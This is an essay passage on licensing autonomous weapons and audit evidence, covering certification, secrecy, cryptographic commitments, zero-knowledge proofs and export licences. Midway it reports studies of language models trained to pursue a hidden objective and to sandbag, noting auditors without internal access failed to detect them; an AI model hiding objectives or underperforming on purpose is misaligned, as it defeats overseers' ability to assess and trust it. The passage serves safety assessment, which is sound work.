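A defence ministry has a reason to read the evidence generously when it approves a system that it is also buying and wants to use soon. The United States may soon put more of these roles in one organisation. The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run its own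 operational tests. It was not clear in October whether Congress would adopt that part of the bill (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the two officials leading the Pentagon's project promise that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems the armed forces buy in quantity. New systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Realistic exercises would improve on paperwork, and combat performance is very relevant evidence. But evidence from combat arrives only after a commander has relied on the system. The Pentagon will also need a written dependability case, which records the failed trials and explains which conditions the successes cover.

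Licences could be granted by an authority inside the defence ministry whose staff, budget and promotions do not depend on the people who want the system. This is more realistic than using a civilian regulator, which would also reduce the conflict of interest but may lack the necessary security clearances and military knowledge. Few governments would let a civilian regulator block a weapon during a war.

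Britain's Ministry of Defence set up a separate regulator for military aviation after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, carried out by people who assumed the aircraft was safe. In the United States, Congress created a director of operational test and evaluation in 1983, who reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half in 2025. A separate office therefore offers limited protection if a defence ministry controls its size.

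### Certification or continuous control

The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, would rely on certification even for some weapons that nobody supervises after launch. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she objects that "meaningful human control" has no settled meaning. The phrase could mean that someone presses a button 4,000 miles from the target, or that someone watches the weapon until impact in conditions where people often make mistakes.

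Cummings gives two examples. In 1994, American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had full control of their weapons but little time and poor information. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away, killing three journalists. Faulty maps contributed to the error, and the official review of the target did not catch it.

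Cummings concludes that people exercise the most meaningful control when they decide in advance what to attack and under what conditions. She therefore proposes two certifications. A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate and state the conditions that keep it so. The developers and the armed service would then have to prove that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she thought weapons relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets fell far short of it. She would also end the legal protection that American manufacturers have when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield.

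One reply is that certification can fail in the same way as control. The embassy bombing followed the kind of advance approval that Cummings prefers. She accepts that such mistakes happen but argues that it is at least clear who is accountable for them. She also concedes that engineers do not yet know how to certify systems that use machine learning, or how to predict when these systems will misidentify objects.

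Performing better than people on average may not be enough either, because weapons with the same software tend to make the same mistake, while pilots make different ones. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools one weapon can probably fool them all. The target's status may also change after launch, as when a civilian bus carries soldiers only for a while.

Certification and supervision catch different errors, so a licence can require both. For a missile aimed at a bridge, the licence can rely mainly on advance approval, although someone should still check for civilian traffic shortly before launch. For an attack on vehicles moving among civilian cars, the licence should require a person to approve each shot. If a mission would not give that person enough time to make a real decision, the authority should exclude that mission from the licence.

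## Disclosing evidence while protecting sensitive technology

Before licensing the reconnaissance aircraft, an authority has to find out how well the software recognises poles, where it fails and how much wind the aircraft can stand, all of which an enemy would also want to know. In *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a blog post from Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), Stuart Nelson asks how anyone can explain a defence system's training data, assumptions and limitations without exposing secrets to adversaries. He mentions model cards, short standard descriptions of an AI model, but thinks the right balance is still hard to find.

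Balancing disclosure against protection is easier for one piece of information at a time, by asking who needs it and what harm its release would do.

### What each party needs

| Party | Needs | Can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing authority | The whole dependability case, including failed trials, and enough access to check it | Manufacturing methods |
| Commander | The limits, the chance of success within them and what happens beyond them | Source code and training data |
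| Ally operating nearby | Where the system may go, how it reacts to other forces and its fallback action | How it recognises objects |
| Public | Who approved it, on what kind of evidence, and who answers for any harm | Exact limits and test data |

An allied helicopter crew flying over the same river needs to know that the reconnaissance aircraft will climb if its monitor acts, because it could hit their helicopter. If the ally wants to use the aircraft, the ally's commander needs everything in the second row, and the ally's licensing authority may want much of the first row.

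Allies will need this kind of assurance soon, because a crew could depend on a sensor that another country designed and tested. Under AUKUS, a defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, Britain will lead development of three payloads for uncrewed underwater vehicles, including a sonar and an anti-submarine sensor. All three countries' fleets will be able to use the payloads from 2027, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*. The Royal Navy will also be able to fit American and Australian payloads, according to the UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*.

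The harm from a leak depends on what leaks. Design secrets, such as the trained network that recognises poles, would help an enemy copy the aircraft or look for ways to fool it. Trade secrets, such as a cheap method of labelling training pictures, would mainly help a competitor, so protecting them is a poor reason to withhold evidence from a government assessor. Test data could show an enemy where the aircraft performs badly, and the operating limits could show when it will not fly.

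### What an enemy gains from knowing a limit

Suppose the wind is above the reconnaissance aircraft's limit in 20% of hours, and in every other hour the aircraft photographs whatever moves on a certain road. If an enemy sends ten convoys at random times, the army can expect to photograph eight of them. An enemy who knows the limit can send all ten in the windy hours, and the army will photograph none.

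But any enemy can guess that small aircraft struggle in strong wind. An enemy that guesses too low a limit, and moves in the windiest 30% of hours, escapes two-thirds of the time. If it guesses too high, and moves only in the windiest 10%, it always escapes but has half as many hours to move in as it would if it knew the limit. Keeping the exact limit secret therefore helps less than the first comparison suggests, because the enemy can already make a good guess.

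An enemy can also learn the limit by watching. If the aircraft flies whenever the wind allows, an enemy who checks on it in 50 randomly chosen hours has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of checking during at least one of the 5% of hours when the wind is just below the limit. An army should therefore expect the secret to last for weeks rather than years, and plan for its loss. For example, if a ground patrol watches the road in a quarter of the hours too windy to fly, an enemy who knows the limit escapes only 75% of the time.

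A wind limit is fairly harmless to disclose because the enemy has to wait for the wind. A weakness that the enemy can exploit at will, such as software that a decoy can fool, is much more sensitive. Limits that protect civilians are also difficult to disclose. If an enemy learns that the aircraft may never go below 50 metres near houses, it has a reason to park its lorries beside houses, yet the people in those houses would want to know about this limit more than any other.

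### Testing with and without access to the design

The simplest way to protect a design is to test the system without inspecting its internal workings. Assessors fly the aircraft, or give its software images and record the answers, and the developer reveals only how the system behaves. This is enough to estimate a failure rate in conditions like those of the test. The earlier calculation of 299 sorties required no knowledge of the software.

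Such tests can easily miss rare failures that an enemy could cause deliberately. For example, the software might overlook any pole next to a certain pattern of stripes, which appears by chance in one picture in ten million. At one picture a second, 299 sorties of 45 minutes produce about 807,000 pictures, so there is only about an 8% chance that the pattern appears during testing. An enemy who discovered it could paint it beside every pole on the route.

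In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compare testing AI systems in general from outside with two fuller kinds of access. "White-box" access lets assessors examine the inside of a model and run calculations on it. For instance, they can calculate how a small change to each pixel of a picture would affect the model's answer, then alter the picture step by step until the model makes a mistake, rather than rely on finding one by chance. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests, which suggest what to test. If the training pictures contain no snow, for example, assessors know to try pictures with snow. Casper and colleagues conclude that testing from outside is not enough for a rigorous audit, and that auditors should state what access they had.

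A later experiment supports them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams had the model's internal parameters and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helped.

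Full access does not guarantee success either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, describes a team that could not reliably identify language models trained to underperform on purpose, although some of its methods used the models' internals. Both experiments concerned language models, but assessors of a camera's neural network face the same difficulty, because they may observe a mistake without being able to find its cause.

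A government can give fuller access to assessors with security clearance. The developer then reveals nearly everything, but to very few people. To reduce the risk further, Casper and colleagues suggest having assessors work on the developer's premises or through an interface that lets them run calculations on the model but not copy it. They also suggest contractual penalties for leaks. Assessors can establish more under this arrangement than under any other, but few people have both the clearance and the skill to test neural networks.

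Review by a small group of cleared experts can fail even if nothing leaks, because the experts may depend on the same ministry and the same few companies for their next job, and nobody outside can check their conclusions. Including an assessor from another armed service or a close ally would help.

### A public licence with a classified annex

A licence can have a public part and a classified annex. For the reconnaissance aircraft, the public part might name the system, the licensing authority, the officer responsible, the general type of mission and the expiry date. It might also state that the limits cover wind, obstacles and flight near houses, and that an independent body chose the trials. The annex would contain the numerical limits and the evidence, and would be available to the licensing authority, the commander and anyone who later investigates an accident.

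The public would learn who examined the aircraft, but not whether the examination was any good. The arrangement needs no new technology, although a crew in the field must have a secure way to read the annex.

Splitting a licence into a public part and a restricted annex fails if officials move everything awkward into the annex. A public part that permits flights "in suitable conditions" gives readers no information. A useful test is whether an inquiry could later use both parts to state publicly that a crew broke a limit. The British board that investigated the Tornado shootdown did something similar when it reported that Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles were too broad but did not publish them.

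If the authority announced the licence's suspension immediately, an enemy would know that the aircraft was not flying. Publishing it a few months later would still let the public see how often the aircraft had caused trouble.

### Proving which version was tested

An authority may test version 4.2 of the software and later find that an aircraft crashed while running a different version. A cryptographic commitment can establish which version was tested and which was running in the crash without revealing the software to anyone.

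The usual method is a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The steps are simple:

1. The authority calculates the string for the software it tested and records it in the licence.
2. The aircraft's start-up check calculates the string for the installed software.
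3. If the two strings match, the aircraft has the tested version. If not, it stays on the ground.

Anyone may see the string, because it does not reveal the software. A short secret, such as a wind limit, needs more care, because an enemy could calculate the strings for every limit from 1 to 30 m/s in steps of 0.1, only 291 calculations, and see which one matched the published string. Officials should therefore add a long random number to the limit before they calculate the string, and keep that number secret until an inquiry needs it. The authority could then publish a string for the whole classified annex, so that nobody could rewrite the limits after an accident without being detected.

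Commitments can also expose missing tests. If developers must record a string for each version before testing starts, and ten strings appear in the record but only one set of results, the authority knows to ask about the other nine. The requirement does not catch a developer who runs private tests first and records only the version that did well.

A commitment can show that two files are identical, but it doesn't show that the software works well. Corrupted software could also report the string that the crew expects, so separate, protected hardware should calculate it. The aircraft's behaviour also depends on its map, settings and sensors, each of which needs its own check. If a system keeps learning in service, the string will stop matching as soon as the software changes, so the crew would know that nobody has tested the new version.

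### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. To use one here, the developer would first commit to the secret network. The assessor would then supply 10,000 pictures, and the developer would return the network's answers with a proof that the committed network produced them. The assessor could calculate how many poles the network missed but would learn almost nothing else about the network.

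This would suit an ally that wants to check a claim about accuracy when the developer's government will not let the network leave the country. The proof covers the calculation but does not establish whether the pictures resemble the battlefield or whether the aircraft's camera takes pictures of the same quality. The assessor is still testing from outside, so the proof does not help to find the pattern of stripes.

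The time needed to compute each proof is another limit. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 proofs would take 104 days on one machine. An aircraft's recognition software is likely to be far smaller and therefore much quicker to prove. These proofs normally require rounding the network's numbers, so testers have to check that the rounded version behaves like the version used in flight.

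*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applies a related idea to physical objects. It proposes a way for arms control inspectors to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. The owner secretly loads detectors with the reverse of the image a real warhead would leave. Inspectors then pass neutrons through the object. If it matches the real warhead, the two patterns cancel out and the detectors show a featureless result. But the inspectors still have to know that the warhead used for comparison was real. Likewise, someone must open the aircraft's system and examine it properly at least once before later proofs about it can provide much assurance.

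### What export licences control

An export licence permits its holder to transfer controlled goods, software or technology abroad. A company that applies for an individual British licence describes the items, gives their value and technical specifications, and says who will use them and for what. The government may also ask for a signed undertaking from the end user. It can restrict the destination, the quantity, the use and any re-export.

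For open general licences, by contrast, the government publishes the terms in advance, and any exporter who meets them can register. To register for the AUKUS licence, for example, an exporter selects it on an official website and enters details such as its organisation's name, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Open general licence AUKUS nations guidance note*.

The British AUKUS licence mirrors an American exemption from arms export rules. Both the exporter and the recipient had to be on a list of authorised users, according to *NTE 2024/18* (2024), a notice from the Export Control Joint Unit, the British office that handles these licences. The three AUKUS governments also agreed on a list of excluded technology. Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* (2026) describes a US rule, published in December 2025, that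 added a separate exemption for re-exports and other transfers that support the three countries' armed forces. On 8 April 2026, Britain issued a new version of its licence that permits exports to any Australian, US or UK armed forces, including when they are deployed, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/10* (2026).

That version replaced the Export Control Joint Unit's *Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations)* (2025), which the government revoked the same day. The 2025 licence required exporters to keep records for at least four years, admit auditors and encrypt classified software before sending it. It also barred them from sending items to a partner for use in products bound for a country outside AUKUS.

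The 2025 version also excluded uncrewed aircraft with a range of 300 km or more. That exclusion would not have applied to the reconnaissance aircraft, which flies at 20 m/s for at most an hour and so has a range of at most 72 km.

The 2025 licence also did not cover "engineering analysis" for crewed submarines or for components of payloads that the United States had classified. The term included the computer models, simulations and test facilities that engineers use to evaluate performance, which make up much of a dependability case. A navy might therefore have received a component under the open licence while the exporter needed separate permission to send the evidence that it worked. Governments that share underwater payloads should approve the equipment and its evidence together.

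The other open licence covers the Global Combat Air Programme, through which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a combat aircraft. The licence's current version dates from 9 September 2026. It permits transfers that the programme needs to the partner nations and "supply chain nations", for anything from development and testing to use and disposal, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/19* (2026). It also allows limited, authorised activities involving observer nations. Canada became the first observer nation in July, and will get direct insight into the programme but no role in its decisions, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Canada joins GCAP fighter programme as observer nation*.

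The version it replaced, the Export Control Joint Unit's *Open General Licence (Global Combat Air Programme)* (2024), restricted recipients in the partner nations to approved contractors and the armed forces or government bodies that would operate or buy the aircraft. It excluded complete uncrewed aircraft and any components specially designed for them. An exporter needed an eligibility letter from the Ministry of Defence and had to supply contact details, a registration number, proof that both sides had contracts on the programme, and a brief reason. The ministry did not ask for test results and aimed to process most requests within ten working days.

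None of the conditions of use in these two earlier licences limited what a system may do autonomously, and the notices announcing the current versions mention no such limit. The licences control who receives an item and for what purpose. An authorised user could therefore fly the reconnaissance aircraft among poles in a 12 m/s wind without breaking an export condition of this kind. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Global project licence* describes another type of export licence, for multinational projects, which can cover more sensitive items and finished products. A government could in principle make following the operational licence a condition of an individual export licence, but it would struggle to check that the recipient complied because export auditors inspect the exporter's records, not the recipient's flights.

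Some export rules depend on an item's price, which is a poor guide to its importance for safety. In September 2026 Britain introduced another open licence for certain military items that go into systems built in France, Germany or Spain, provided that the British content is worth no more than 20% of the whole. A British run-time monitor that costs £10,000 makes up only 10% of the value of a £100,000 aircraft. But every claim about the aircraft staying inside its limits may depend on the monitor, so whoever licenses the aircraft will need evidence from the monitor's British developer.

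### When secrecy hides weak evidence

The case for secrecy is serious. An enemy who learns about a weakness can use it the next day, while engineers may need months to repair and retest the software. Nobody can take the information back once it is out. Small leaks from several allies can also add up to a complete picture.

But secrecy also makes it easier to hide weak evidence or to overlook its weakness. Suppose a dependability case contains a serious mistake, and each independent reviewer has a 50% chance of finding it. Using four reviewers instead of one cuts the chance that the mistake is missed from 50% to about 6%. If each reviewer also has a 1% chance of leaking the case, the chance of a leak rises from 1% to about 4%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the first few extra reviewers are usually worth the risk. The benefit is smaller if the reviewers all trained together,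 because they will tend to miss the same things.

Anyone who wants to withhold information should therefore have to say what an enemy would do differently after learning it. The failure rate among tall obstacles passes this test, because an enemy could park its vehicles there. The fact that a developer tested ten versions and reported one fails it, because disclosure would only embarrass the developer, and the authority needs to know. Each secret should also have a review date. For example, there is little reason to protect a wind limit once the enemy has watched the aircraft for a year.

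Where a developer still refuses access, the authority should grant a narrower licence. If assessors can test the system only from outside, the authority might license daytime photography of places the enemy has not had a chance to prepare, but not flights near obstacles that the enemy could have painted. This gives a developer who wants a wider licence a reason to disclose more. Without this rule, a developer's best option would be to withhold bad evidence by calling it secret.

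If officials use an AI system to write a summary of the secret evidence that is safe to share with people who cannot see it, a person who has read the evidence should check the summary and sign it. LASR warns that explanations written by AI can obscure the real reasons for a decision or hide flaws.

### The least a commander must be told

A commander cannot fairly answer for a danger that somebody else knew about and concealed. It follows that a commander must always know:

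- every limit on conditions and actions, in terms that the crew can check
- how often the system succeeds in conditions like the present ones, and how much testing supports that figure
- what happens if it goes beyond each limit, and how suddenly
- how an enemy might make it fail, or at least what to do about it
- what it will do if it reaches a limit or loses contact
- whether the authority has withheld anything, and on what general subject

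The commander does not need the source code, the training images or an account of how the network recognises a pole, because none of these would change the decision to launch.

An enemy could work out the limits even if they were sealed in a device so that captured commanders and crews could not reveal them. The crew would enter the wind and the type of terrain, and the device would display only "fly" or "do not fly". An enemy who captured the device could enter different wind speeds, and finding a limit between 1 and 15 m/s, to the nearest metre per second, would take at most four tries if each one halved the remaining range. The device would also prevent planning, because a commander whose troops will reach the river at dawn needs to know tonight what wind would ground the aircraft. A crew that never sees the limit also cannot notice when somebody has programmed it wrongly.

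Commanders also need to know what could happen if they exceed each limit, because in an emergency they may have to decide whether to break one. Exceeding a time limit by two minutes might only use some of the reserve battery, while flying in wind 2 m/s over the limit might blow the aircraft into a pole. A commander who sees only the two numbers can't tell which limit is safer to exceed.

Enemy tricks are the hardest item on the list. If hundreds of people learn exactly which decoy fools the software, the enemy will probably hear that it works. The authority can sometimes tell the commander what to do without giving the reason, for instance by requiring a second source to confirm any vehicle near the crossing before anyone fires at it. This is acceptable only if following the instruction removes the danger. The Patriot crew in Kuwait needed to know that a friendly aircraft descending towards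 its base could look like a missile, rather than just receive a general warning to be careful, even though that fact also revealed a weakness in the system.

If the authority considers such a fact too sensitive to share with a particular commander, it should assign the system to a unit it trusts with the information or remove the affected missions from the licence.
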